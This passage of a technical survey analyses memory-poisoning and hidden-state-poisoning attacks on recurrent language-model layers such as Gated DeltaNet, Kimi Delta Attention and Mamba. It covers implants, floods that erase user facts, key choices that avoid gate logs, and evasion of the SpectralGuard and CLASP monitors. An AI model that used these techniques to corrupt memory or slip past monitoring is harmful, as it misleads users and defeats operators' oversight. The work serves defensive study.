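Suppose a web page has left an implant in the memory, so that the memory returns the attacker's value for some key. The table shows how much of the implant remains after different kinds of later text. "Other associations" are those whose keys are perpendicular to the keys of the later tokens.

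| Later text | Implant left | Other associations left |
|---|---|---|
| One token with the same key, w = 1, r = 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Three tokens with the same key, w = 0.5, r = 1 | 12.5% | 100% |
| Three tokens with the same key, w = 0.5, r = 0.9 | 9.1% | 72.9% |
| One token with an overlap of 0.6, w = 1, r = 1 | 64% | 100% |
| 500 tokens that write nothing, r = 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| One token that writes nothing, r near 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

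A single full-strength write on the implant's key replaces the implant with the user's value and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. A full clear also works as intended, whereas in Titans, when the memory was cleared five tokens after the implant was written, 59% of the implant returned from the momentum buffer.

The figures change if a developer lets w go up to 2, an option that Yang and colleagues mention because it helps a model track changing states. Three writes at w = 1.5 leave −12.5% of the old answer, and one write at w = 2 leaves all of it with its sign reversed, so a strong correction in such a layer doesn't necessarily erase anything.

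### The same arithmetic against the user

The same numbers apply when the first column describes hostile text and the second describes a fact the user supplied. One full-strength hostile token on the same key replaces the fact, and 500 tokens at r = 0.99 remove nearly everything.

The attacker and the defender need to know different things. To overwrite one fact, the attacker has to write text whose keys match it, which is feasible when the fact is predictable. For example, a page aimed at customer-service agents could state a different refund limit. To remove an implant, a user has to restate whatever the attacker changed, and will often not know what that was. Uniform forgetting doesn't require knowing this, but it also erases the user's facts.

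An attacker can also combine the two in one token. The retention r multiplies only the old memory, so a token with w = 1 and r near 0 leaves M holding the attacker's association and almost nothing else. Momentum DeltaNet limits how strongly a layer can write while forgetting little, but Gated DeltaNet has no such limit. A hostile token could write at full strength with r near 1, and the rest of the memory would look normal.

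The gate allows very strong forgetting. Hatamizadeh and colleagues define the fraction of memory kept as r = exp(−s × softplus(x)), where s is a learned scale, x is a weighted sum of the token's vector plus a learned constant, and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. So r is always below 1 and can get arbitrarily close to 0. With s = 1 and x = 5, one token would leave 0.7% of the memory. It is unknown whether any real text pushes a trained gate that far.

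### Repeated text and varied text

A flood can work through either kind of erasure, but repeating the same text affects the two differently. At w = 1, the bracketed term I − k kᵀ is a projection that removes everything stored in the direction of k, so applying it again does nothing. At lower w, repetition removes that content gradually and then stops having an effect. An older fact whose key overlaps the repeated one by 0.6 loses at most 36% of its strength this way, however long the repetition lasts. Erasure through the scalar r has no such limit, because every token multiplies the whole memory by r again.

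Varied text keeps erasing new directions in the memory. The table gives the average share of an old association that survives a flood, for random keys with 128 entries and w = 0.5.

| Flood tokens | One token repeated, r = 1 | Varied text, r = 1 | One token repeated, r = 0.999 | Varied text, r = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 128 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 87.3% | 53.3% |
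| 500 | 99.2% | 14.1% | 60.2% | 8.6% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 0.04% | 13.4% | 0.005% |

A repeated sentence falls between these cases. If it has 20 tokens with different keys, it can erase at most 20 of the 128 directions, which leaves about 84% of a typical association. The real losses are probably larger than those in the table. The layer passes keys through a function that makes most of their entries positive or close to zero, so real keys tend to overlap more than random ones.

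An attacker who can choose the keys can erase more than random text would. With w = 1 and r = 1 throughout, 128 tokens with mutually perpendicular keys would erase everything in a memory of this size, while 128 random tokens would leave about 37%. Because r stays at 1, an operator who logged only the forgetting gate would see nothing unusual. In practice the attack is harder, because a layer has several heads (16 in these models) that compute different keys from the same token, and the text would have to cover the directions in every head that holds the fact.

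### Needles in haystacks

Yang and colleagues tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on three tasks from the RULER benchmark. Each task hides one short statement, the needle, in a long filler text and asks for it afterwards. The filler is repetitive in one task and consists of essays in the other two. None of this text is hostile, so these are benign floods. The table gives the percentage of needles recalled from 4,000 tokens.

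| Needle and filler | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repeated text | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| Number in essays | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| UUID (a long random identifier) in essays | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet, which erases only by key, recalls nearly every needle from repeated text but fewer than a fifth from essays of the same length. It still scores 98.8 on repeated text at 8,000 tokens. The needles in the two tasks are similar, so the filler probably explains most of the difference, as the projection argument predicts.

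The scalar gate does more damage in Mamba-2, which has no key-matched erasure. Mamba-2's score drops to 30.4 at 8,000 repeated tokens, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the model forgets too quickly. Decay may not be the only cause, because without the delta rule's subtraction, copies of the repeated filler can pile up to many times the needle's strength.

Gated DeltaNet scores 91.8 on the same test, so its gate must erase very little on repeated text. To keep even a tenth of a needle over 8,000 tokens, the heads that store it can forget an average of at most about 0.0003 of their memory per token. The gate evidently learned to keep r high on this filler, but it may not do so on text chosen by an attacker.

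With essays as filler, Gated DeltaNet recalls 92.2% of the numbers at 4,000 tokens, against 18.6% for DeltaNet. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the gate clearing irrelevant material before it interferes with the number to be recalled. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's score falls to 29.6% and Mamba-2's to 17.0%. The models were trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens, so their gates were never trained to retain information for longer. An attacker could cause at least as much forgetting as the benchmark does by copying its filler, and 8,000 tokens is only the length of a long web page.

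UUIDs are more fragile. At 2,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet recalls 84.2% of them, compared with 47.0% for DeltaNet and 47.6% for Mamba-2, but at 4,000 tokens all three are below 30%. A single wrong character makes an answer useless, so recall can be low even when much of the identifier is still in memory. Account numbers and access codes would probably be just as fragile, whether the user supplied them or an attacker planted them.

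The needle is an out-of-place statement in a long text, much like an implant, so the scores roughly indicate how long an implant lasts when nothing contradicts it and a later question asks for it directly. By that estimate, a planted number in Gated DeltaNet would usually survive 4,000 tokens of essays but would usually be lost by 8,000.

These figures vary from one training run to another. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained their own versions of the same designs, Mamba-2 scored 55.8 on repeated text at 8,000 tokens instead of 30.4, and Gated DeltaNet scored 97.6 instead of 91.8. The ranking stayed the same, but a gap of a few points between designs may only reflect this variation.

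Adding attention can weaken the memory. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained a hybrid that alternates Gated DeltaNet layers with attention over the last 2,000 tokens. On repeated text at 8,000 tokens, it recalled 22.4% of needles, against 97.6% for the version without attention. The hybrid may have learned to rely on its attention window, leaving its memory poorly trained for long recall. An implant and the user's instructions would probably both fade sooner in such a model.

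### One forgetting rate per channel

Gated DeltaNet can't fade an implant without fading everything else in the head equally. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, which replaces the single retention r with a separate one for each key channel, meaning each entry of the key:

M_t = M_{t−1} D_t (I − w_t k_t k_tᵀ) + w_t v_t k_tᵀ

D is a diagonal matrix of the channels' retentions. The layer could clear an implant and keep the user's facts if they occupied different channels, but keys usually spread over many channels. In the next example, the attacker's key is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the user's is (0, 0.6, 0.8), so they share the middle channel and overlap by 0.36. The memory starts with one full-strength association under each key. The last two rows use Gated DeltaNet-2, explained below.

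| Action | Attacker's value left under the attacker's key | User's value left under the user's key | Attacker's value in the answer to the user's query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Uniform decay, r = 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| KDA clears the first channel | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| KDA clears the first two channels | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Full-strength write under the attacker's key | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
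| Gated DeltaNet-2 erases through the first channel, one token | 0.36 | 1 | 0.13 |
| The same, three tokens | 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 |

Clearing the first channel preserves the user's fact but leaves just as much of the attacker's value in the answer to the user's query, because that part is stored in the shared channel. Clearing both channels removes the implant but also erases 36% of the user's fact. A full-strength write under the attacker's key does better, erasing 13%, but it puts a new value under that key, which also leaks into the user's answers.

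The order of decay and key-matched erasure affects how complete a purge is. Cerruti and colleagues put decay first, as above, so a write at w = 1 replaces the old answer completely. The comparison table by Huang and colleagues puts erasure first. Uneven decay would then mix some of the memory's other content back into the answer for the same key. Anyone who relies on overwriting to remove implants should check which order their software uses.

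KDA's finer control doesn't appear to help with retention. In the retrained models, KDA recalled 70.6% of passkeys from 8,000 tokens of repeated text, while Gated DeltaNet recalled 97.6%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't discuss the gap. It may arise because a needle's key spreads over many channels, so fast forgetting in a few of them is enough to distort it. The two designs scored about the same at recalling numbers from essays.

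### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In both Gated DeltaNet and KDA, the same write strength w controls how much old content the layer removes under a key and how much new content it adds, so the layer has to write something in place of any association it removes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* separates the two with an erase gate b, which has one number per key channel, and a write gate, which has one number per value channel. The layer reads the old content using only the key channels that b selects, subtracts that content under the full key, and then adds the parts of the new value that the write gate selects. *Gated DeltaNet-2* keeps KDA's decay. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) also proposes separating erasing from writing.

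This makes it possible to erase one association without weakening another. In the table, a token with the attacker's key sets b to 1 on the first channel and 0 elsewhere, and writes nothing. Each such token cuts the implant to 36% of its previous size, so three tokens leave 5%. The user's fact stays at full strength because the user's key doesn't use the first channel. KDA can't shrink the implant this way, because clearing the first channel a second time changes nothing.

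So the update rule lets a layer drop an implant and keep its neighbour if the attacker's key uses a channel that the user's key leaves at zero. If the keys share both channels, as with (0.8, 0.6) for the implant and (0.6, 0.8) for the user's fact, a token that cuts the implant to 36% by erasing through the first channel also cuts the user's fact to 54%. Nothing in the rule marks which association came from an attacker, and the attacker's tokens set b too. A hostile page could therefore remove one of the user's facts and, where the keys allow it, leave the surrounding ones untouched, which would be harder to notice than a flood.

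Separate gates also bring back a weakness that the delta rule had removed. If b is near 0 and the write gate is near 1, the layer adds the new value without subtracting the old one. Repeated hostile statements would then accumulate, as in linear attention, and outweigh other content that the same query retrieves. Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't publish the gate values their models use, so how often this combination occurs is unknown.

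A developer could prevent most of this by making the two gates equal. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained such a version, with the same number of parameters, to measure how much independent gates help. It scored 85.2 on the hardest single-needle task at 2,000 tokens, compared with 89.8 for the version with independent gates, and averaged 29.52 compared with 29.88 across six retrieval tasks with real documents. The loss from tying the gates therefore looks small, though the comparison rests on one training run of each version.

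The best benign test of whether a layer can handle one association without disturbing its neighbours is to hide several key–value pairs in filler text and ask for one of them.

| Tokens | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | KDA | Gated DeltaNet-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 58.0 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| 2,000 | 21.2 | 37.0 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| 4,000 | 21.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 37.8 |

Separate erase and write gates help at every length, by 7 to 15 points over the next best design, while channel-wise decay alone gives no consistent gain over Gated DeltaNet. Most of the benefit comes from the erase gate. Averaging the write gate to a single number gave a score of 35.2 at 4,000 tokens, and averaging the erase gate instead gave 30.6. Gated DeltaNet-2 still gives the wrong answer more than 60% of the time at that length, and a layer that often confuses neighbouring facts on harmless text is unlikely to remove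 a hostile one cleanly.

### Which released models use these layers

Some widely available models use layers of this kind. Zhang, Lin and colleagues released the weights of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that combines KDA layers with attention layers. Kimi (2026), the model family's own site, describes the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as built on KDA. K3's model card lists open weights and a context of a million tokens, and includes long coding tasks among the model's uses. The independent writer Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts KDA in 69 of K3's 93 text layers and notes that K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, keeps all 69.

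*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that also uses KDA, with three KDA layers for every full-attention layer. In trials on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, its developers found that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA raised mathematics scores by about two to six points. Those gains on general tasks explain the switch better than the needle tests, in which KDA often did no better than Gated DeltaNet.

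The evidence for Gated DeltaNet itself is less direct. The AliceAI report describes Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, as using Gated DeltaNet with one decay coefficient per head. *FlashQLA* (2026) cites an April 2026 Qwen post about the team's software for running such layers. Gated DeltaNet-2 has public code. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested it in a hybrid with 31.6 billion parameters, where it beat KDA on nearly every benchmark, but they didn't run the needle tests at that size.

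Because many of these weights are open, an attacker can search for tokens that match a particular fact or push r down. The full-attention layers keep a separate entry for every earlier token, so a flood that empties M doesn't remove the user's instructions from those layers, and the model may still recall them. Purging M doesn't remove the hostile page from those layers either, so an operator who restores a saved M also has to cut the page's entries from the attention cache, as with the attention window in Titans.

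## Mamba: text that makes a model forget what came before

The attacks on Gated DeltaNet described so far are calculations, but an attack on Mamba has been measured. In a study posted in January 2026 and later revised, Le Mercier and colleagues at Ghent University inserted a short phrase in the middle of a prompt and found that Mamba became worse at answering questions about the text before the phrase. They call the attack hidden state poisoning, because "hidden state" is the usual name for Mamba's memory.

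### How the step size sets what survives

A Mamba layer stores its memory as many separate numbers. At each token it computes a positive step size Δ from the token's vector, and each stored number h then changes as follows:

h ← r h + (1 − r) u, where r = exp(−Δ a)

Here a is a positive decay speed that training fixes for that number, and u is what the current token writes. A large Δ pushes the retention r towards 0, so the new token's content replaces the old. A small Δ leaves the number almost unchanged. The step size Δ therefore controls both forgetting and writing, whereas Gated DeltaNet has a separate gate for each.

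The table shows how much old content survives six tokens in a slow-fading number (a = 1) and a fast-fading one (a = 16).

| Step size at each token | Slow: r per token | Slow: left after six | Fast: r per token | Fast: left after six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 99.4% | 0.984 | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 54.9% | 0.202 | 0.007% |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.25% | about 0 | about 0 |

Le Mercier and colleagues base their argument on tokens that keep every r in the layer at or below some value ρ less than 1. After a run of L such tokens, at most ρ^L of the old content remains. What the run's early tokens wrote shrinks too, but what the last token wrote has not yet shrunk. In the bottom row of the table, the last token supplies 63% of the slow number's value, and the last three supply 95%.

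The attacker's text must be long enough to make the old content smaller than the last token's write. If the old content starts out ten times as large as that write, this takes two tokens with ρ at 0.3, four at 0.5, 22 at 0.9 and 114 at 0.98.

Every r in Mamba is below 1, so the proof's bound also applies to harmless text, which erases the past too if it runs long enough. An attack needs tokens with a small ρ, and the proof doesn't show that a trained model has them. Later layers may also still be able to read old content that is smaller than the newest write.

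A check on the first layer of Mamba-2.8b partly supports the argument. Le Mercier and colleagues compared the layer's state after a text followed by a six-token string with its state after the string alone. For the best string, the two states had a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The six tokens had mostly overwritten the text's effect on the state, though a remainder of about 8% of the state's size could still be left. Strings optimized even further for this effect usually harmed recall less than ordinary phrases did. Overwriting the first layer's state is therefore not enough to make the model forget, and forgetting must also depend on later layers.

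### How far the argument carries over

Mamba-2 has the same recurrence, but all the numbers in a head share a single r. Le Mercier and colleagues show that the proof works unchanged. One small r clears a whole head, while in the original Mamba the slow-fading numbers can survive a token that clears the fast ones. But the attacker has to push r down in every head that holds the content.

The bound also holds for Gated DeltaNet, because its key-matched erasure can only shrink the old content further. For Kimi Delta Attention, ρ is the largest retention among the key channels. In both designs, unlike in Mamba, text can erase the memory while writing almost nothing to it.

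In Titans, the attacker needs text that makes both r and m small, because the momentum buffer also holds recent content. Suppose six tokens hold r at 0.3 while m stays at 0.9. Content that had settled in M falls to 0.07% of its original size, as it would in Mamba-2, but a write made just before those tokens keeps 80%. These figures assume a matrix memory and unrelated keys, and the bound doesn't cover a network memory.

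The Ghent results give reason for caution about whether a phrase would push a trained gate to such values. Phrases that clearly harmed Mamba had mixed effects on Mamba-2, although the two models share a recurrence. A phrase that works on either model may well do nothing to Gated DeltaNet or Titans, in which case an attacker would have to look for new ones.

### A test of recall after a hostile phrase

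The benchmark, RoBench-25, uses 120 abstracts of papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, which the older models could not have seen in training. Each abstract has two true-or-false questions. GPT-5 wrote them, and a person and then Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them.

Each prompt begins with an abstract, followed by either one of seven plain-language hostile phrases or nothing, then up to six other abstracts as filler, and finally questions about the first abstract. The abstracts average 261 tokens, so the longest prompts have about 1,800 tokens. The score is twice the accuracy minus one, with negative results set to zero, so guessing scores 0 and perfect recall scores 1.

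| Model | Type | No phrase | Range over the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.242 | 0.017 to 0.200 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | Recurrent | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.983 to 1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

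(The prompts for Mamba-2 and Nemotron also included a reminder before the questions to remember the first abstract.)

Mamba's score fell by 62% on average. Because the score starts low, this is a smaller change in accuracy than it sounds. When Le Mercier and colleagues pooled all their prompt settings, Mamba answered 61.5% of questions correctly without a phrase, and five of the seven phrases lowered this by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. Those five drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The other two phrases lowered accuracy by less than two points each, which could be chance.

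The cause of the drop is less clear, but most of it doesn't require an instruction to forget. Le Mercier and colleagues tested two nearly identical phrases, one claiming that the earlier text had been deleted and the other that it had been kept. The first caused a drop of 7.5 points and the second a drop of 5.4.

Erasure may not account for the whole loss either. The reminder, which names the first abstract by its title and comes after the phrase and the filler, raised Mamba's average score under the seven phrases from 0.091 to 0.165, but its score without a phrase only from 0.242 to 0.275. A reminder can't put lost content back into the state, so some of that content was probably still there and the phrase had made it harder to find or use. A warning at the start of the prompt to ignore any request to forget helped less, raising the average under attack to 0.120 but lowering the score without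 a phrase to 0.192.

The comparison with Transformers doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba-2.8b, but its score without a phrase is so close to zero that a phrase could barely lower it. SmolLM3 scores near 1 throughout, but unlike Mamba, it had been tuned to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no tuned Mamba of similar size. They attribute the difference to architecture because the phrases harmed neither the high-scoring Transformer nor the low-scoring one. A Transformer that scored about 0.25, as Mamba did, would have tested that claim better.

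Some of the seven phrases lowered Mamba-2's score and others raised it. A wider search tried 95 phrases, and 37 of them brought the score to zero. Mamba-2 had started at only 0.117, or about 56% accuracy, so a six-point drop in accuracy was enough to bring the score to zero. On 240 questions, chance commonly moves accuracy by about three points. The 37 phrases shared a common form, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them, but the low starting score makes it hard to measure how much Mamba-2 forgot.

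The study also found a scoring fault that could mislead anyone running similar tests on other memory layers. One of the seven phrases changed how software converted the model's output back into text, so a simple scoring script would have cut the first letter from every answer and reported Mamba's accuracy as 0% instead of 59.7%. An automated search for stronger phrases tends to select ones that cause such faults, because they produce the lowest scores. Of the 146 phrases the search tried on Mamba, 38 scored near zero only because of this fault.

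### A second copy in attention

The table suggests that attention protects a model. None of the seven phrases harmed Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which one layer in eight uses attention and the rest are Mamba layers. Nemotron-3-Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers. Six phrases left it at or above its normal score, and the seventh lowered its score from 0.892 to 0.683.

The likely reason is that the attention layers still hold their own entries for the first abstract after a phrase has emptied the recurrent state. The experiments don't isolate the effect of attention, because both hybrids are also much larger than Mamba-2.8b and instruction-tuned. A direct test would compare a hybrid with an attention-free model of the same size and training.

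Jamba failed once, when an optimized string containing a special control token reduced its score to zero. The same string reduced Pythia's score to zero, although Pythia has no recurrent state, while the three instruction-tuned Transformers resisted it. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore treat this as a mixed failure that isn't specific to recurrent memory. The control token did not harm Nemotron. The RoBench-25 results don't show that overwriting the state alone can break a hybrid, at least when the whole prompt has fewer than 2,000 tokens.

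This is mildly reassuring for the released models that use Kimi Delta Attention. The AliceAI model has a slightly larger share of attention layers than Nemotron. But full attention needs more compute and memory as the text gets longer, which recurrent layers are meant to avoid.

He and Garner (2025), in *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention*, try to protect against forgetting without storing every past token. They alternate Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers that can see the first four tokens, roughly the last 768, and any older tokens that a small network has marked as worth keeping. The network scores each token between 0 and 1 for each attention head, and the head keeps tokens that score above 0.5. The method is called learned token eviction because the head drops the others once they leave the recent window. The scoring network adds about 1%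 to the model's parameters.

He and Garner trained models with 0.4 and 1.4 billion parameters. On retrieval tests, these came close to full Transformers and beat hybrids that used only a recent window or a fixed rule for dropping tokens. All the tests used benign text, so nobody has measured how well the method resists hostile text.

Its design suggests some resistance to erasure. A token's score depends only on that token and the six on either side of it, so a hostile page that starts more than six tokens after the user's fact can't change the fact's score. The fact's key and value also already exist by then. But every later token can shrink the recurrent state. In RoBench-25, about 1,560 tokens of filler follow the phrase, so the first abstract would have left the 768-token window by the time of the question. The model could then recall the abstract through attention only if the network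 had marked the right tokens.

He and Garner argue that a passkey or key fact can be recognizable as important even before any token has attended to it much. An access restriction written in ordinary words may be harder to recognize, and Le Mercier and colleagues worry about losing that kind of content.

The attacker can also exploit the scoring network with hostile text that resembles an important fact. Such text would get a high score, and the head would then keep it without decay. An implant that would have faded from the Gated DeltaNet state could persist in this second store. The store also has to stay small for the method to save memory, so hostile tokens with high scores could leave less room for the user's tokens. To retrieve a kept token, the later question has to produce a query that matches its key, and the hostile text may have disturbed the recurrent layers that help compute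 that query.

### Watching the state for collapse

In *SpectralGuard*, Bonetto (2026) proposes a monitor that tries to catch memory loss in Mamba as it happens. It tracks the spectral radius of each layer's update, which for Mamba is the largest r in the layer, the retention of its slowest-fading number. The basic version blocks the input if the radius falls below 0.30 at any of the last ten tokens.

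Ten tokens with every r at 0.31 don't trigger the basic rule, yet they leave less than a thousandth of a percent of the old content. A threshold on the product of the retentions over a stretch of text would track the loss better. The largest r can also stay high while other parts of the layer lose their content. In the middle row of the first table above, the slow number has an r of 0.905 at each token, while the fast number loses almost everything within six tokens. Bonetto acknowledges that an attack would escape the monitor if it corrupted some parts of the state but left the radius intact.

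The stronger version collects statistics about the radius from all 24 layers of a small Mamba model and feeds them to a simple classifier. Bonetto tested both versions on 250 hostile and 250 benign prompts, then against attackers who knew more about the defense.

| Monitor | Attacker | F1 | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Unaware of the monitor | 0.619 | 67% |
| One layer | Evades the threshold | 0.370 | 32% |
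| All layers | Unaware of the monitor | 0.961 | 6% |
| All layers | Evades the threshold | 0.950 | 6% |
| All layers | Imitates benign statistics in all layers | 0.842 | 10% |

The last row is the most useful because a real attacker on an open-weight model can study the monitor. An attacker who did so got a fifth of the hostile prompts past it.

But it is doubtful that the monitor detected memory loss. In the scaling tests, which Bonetto says follow the same protocol, the hostile prompts were texts with their words shuffled. Their average radius in the 130-million-parameter model was 0.9090, against 0.9086 for the benign prompts, so the quantity the monitor was built to measure barely differed between the two groups. The classifier may have learned to recognize scrambled text instead. A control experiment with GPT-2 also suggests this, because a classifier that used only the wording separated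 the two groups perfectly. Bonetto draws no conclusion about architectures from that control.

The paper's other experiments found a much larger effect than the Ghent study did. An attacker with full access to the model lowered the average radius from 0.98 to 0.32, and accuracy on a recall task fell from 72.3% to 19.8%. The paper also reports baseline scores for the 130-million-parameter model that are far above the usual scores for untuned models of that size, at 61.3% on school mathematics problems and 48% on programming tasks. These experiments are weak evidence for how much an attacker can erase until someone repeats them.

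Bonetto also lowered the radius directly, without any hostile text. Limiting it to 0.99 in a single layer cut accuracy from 100% to 2% on 100 prompts. This supports the claim that retention controls recall, but even this mild limit nearly eliminated recall, so the experiment can't show where a warning threshold should lie.

Thresholds don't transfer between models either. In Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, the average radius was 0.294 on benign prompts and 0.256 on hostile ones, so a monitor that kept the default threshold of 0.30 would flag much of the benign text. With a threshold chosen for Zamba2, F1 was 0.891, though the prompts were generated with the same method as before. Attention in a hybrid may also hide the damage from users, so a low radius doesn't measure how much worse the answers are.

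### Recognizing the text that causes the loss

Le Mercier and colleagues looked at the vectors that Mamba's layers output, rather than at retention. In layers 28 to 37 of the 64 in Mamba-2.8b, these vectors were longer just after a hostile phrase. The researchers report a correlation of −0.97 between the vectors' length in layer 29 and recall. But the lengths and scores they published give a correlation of only about −0.16 for prompts with no added instructions. The phrase that produced the longest vectors was one of the two that barely harmed recall, and without it the correlation is still only −0.66. So the vectors do change when Mamba reads these phrases, but their length is a poor measure of how much it has forgotten.

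A detector can recognize hostile text as long as the text changes the model in a distinctive way. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) uses a separate Mamba model to read each document before the main model does. A classifier then labels each token as hostile or benign, using selected entries of the output vectors and summary statistics from 26 layers. The test documents were 2,483 résumés, each in three copies: one clean, one with hostile phrases and one with harmless phrases of similar form. There were 15 phrases of each kind.

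When the classifier had seen the same phrases in training, its F1 for whole documents was 99.3%. When one phrase was missing from training, F1 averaged 96.9%. In the hardest test, a whole group of similarly structured phrases was missing, and F1 averaged 91.6%, with 82.2% for the worst group. The researchers chose the decision threshold that gave the best F1 in each test, so a deployed detector would probably do somewhat worse.

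Hostile documents made up a third of the test set, but they would be much rarer in practice. Judging by the figures for the worst group, the detector flags about 9% of innocent résumés and catches 83% of hostile ones. If one résumé in a hundred were hostile, it would flag about eleven innocent applicants for every real attack it caught. The most common false alarms came from ordinary tokens such as semicolons, the pronoun "I" and the words "System" and "Answer". Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every flagged résumé, partly because false alarms could affect applicants with some writing styles more than others.

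They did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it and tried to avoid it. They expect it to transfer to other kinds of document because it uses Mamba's internal response instead of topic words, but they haven't tested this either.

Since the detector runs its own Mamba, an operator could place it in front of a Titans or Gated DeltaNet model without changing that model. But it would still be detecting text that disturbs Mamba, and the phrases that open another model's forgetting gate may be completely different. A more direct monitor for those models would record the retention r for each head in each layer and multiply the values over the last few hundred tokens. This would add little computation because the layers already compute r. The operator would have to set the alarm level on benign text that includes real changes of subject, because a well-trained gate should forget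 at those points too.

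## Gated KalmaNet and Elastic Test-Time Training: forgetting by other rules

In Titans, Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, forgetting shrinks the memory towards zero. Two newer designs work differently. Gated KalmaNet, from November 2025, keeps past writes as evidence and gives older evidence less weight, while Elastic Test-Time Training, from April 2026, pulls the memory back towards a reference copy. Both groups designed their rules for better recall and steadier updates, not as defences, and neither tested its rule on hostile text. Any claim about how the rules affect implants and floods is therefore an inference from the equations.

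### A memory that averages its evidence

A delta-rule layer corrects its memory against the current token only. Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Gated KalmaNet*, define the memory as the matrix M that best fits everything the layer has read. It minimizes

λ ‖M‖² + the sum over past tokens i of g_i ‖M k_i − v_i‖²

Here g_i is the weight of token i and λ is a penalty that keeps the entries of M small. This is ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule to data. The solution is M = U (H + λI)⁻¹, so the layer only has to carry two running sums:

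U_t = r_t U_{t−1} + w_t v_t k_tᵀ

H_t = r_t H_{t−1} + w_t k_t k_tᵀ

U adds up the values under their keys, and H records how heavily the text has used each key. Multiplying U by the inverse of H turns the sum into an average. A token's weight g is its own w times every retention r applied since, so older tokens count for less. In the original design w is always 1, but Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) later made it a gate in *Priming*.

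The design comes from the Kalman filter, a signal-processing method that estimates a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The exact filter works one token at a time and loses accuracy in the low-precision arithmetic used to train large models, so Peng and colleagues approximate it. They assume that the hidden quantity never changes, and rely on the fading weights to follow changes of subject. They set λ to 0.02 times the size of H (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They use 30 steps of an iterative solver to approximate the inverse's effect on each query, without computing the inverse itself.

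### Nine honest writes and one hostile one

Suppose nine tokens write the value 0 under one key, a hostile token writes 1 under the same key, and the layer reads nothing else. The memory's output for that key then shows how much of the attacker's value it returns.

| Memory | Hostile write comes last | Nine hostile writes come last | Hostile write comes before the nine honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
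| Delta rule, w = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Delta rule, w = 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Ridge regression, r = 1 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Ridge regression, r = 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Ridge regression, r = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

With a full-strength delta write, the last write to a key determines the value it returns. Ridge regression without fading ignores the order of the writes and returns their average, slightly reduced by λ. One hostile write against nine honest ones moves the answer a tenth of the way to the hostile value, and the attacker needs nine hostile writes to move it halfway. Fading moves the result back towards the last write because it gives the older honest writes less weight.

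Peng and colleagues explain the difference through uncertainty. After nine measurements along a key, a Kalman filter's uncertainty is fairly low, so the tenth has little influence. They show that DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet approximate the same filter but hold the uncertainty fixed, so a tenth statement can count as much as the first.

Averaging protects the statement repeated most often, which may be the attacker's. If a web page repeats a false refund limit nine times and the user corrects it once, the answer moves only a tenth of the way to the correct limit. The delta rule at full strength would have replaced the false limit immediately.

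The protection also weakens with time. With r at 0.99, a hostile write directly after the nine honest ones determines 10% of the answer. If 200 tokens that write nothing separate them, it determines 46%, because r fades the evidence at every token, even those unrelated to that key. An attacker whose page arrives late in a long session therefore needs fewer repetitions.

The write gate can lower or raise the attacker's share. If it gives the hostile token a w of 0.1, the share falls from 10% to 1%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a small w as treating the token as a noisy observation. But if the gate gave the honest tokens 0.1 and the hostile one 1, the share would be 52%.

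The layer's gate also undermines the averaging. It mixes the regression's answer with U q, the plain read that linear attention returns, which grows with every repetition. With an equal mix and nine hostile writes, the layer returns about 4.7 instead of 0.49. Peng and colleagues added this path to help training. Removing it lowered their average on short tests only from 58.89 to 58.39, but recall in long synthetic texts and answers about long documents got much worse. They don't publish the mixing proportions of a trained gate.

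### Repetition as a flood

Gated KalmaNet reverses the result for Gated DeltaNet, where varied text erased far more than repetition did. The next table gives the share of an old association that the memory still returns for its key after a flood. Keys are random with 128 entries, and r is 1. Gated DeltaNet writes at w = 0.5, while Gated KalmaNet writes at w = 1 and solves its regression exactly.

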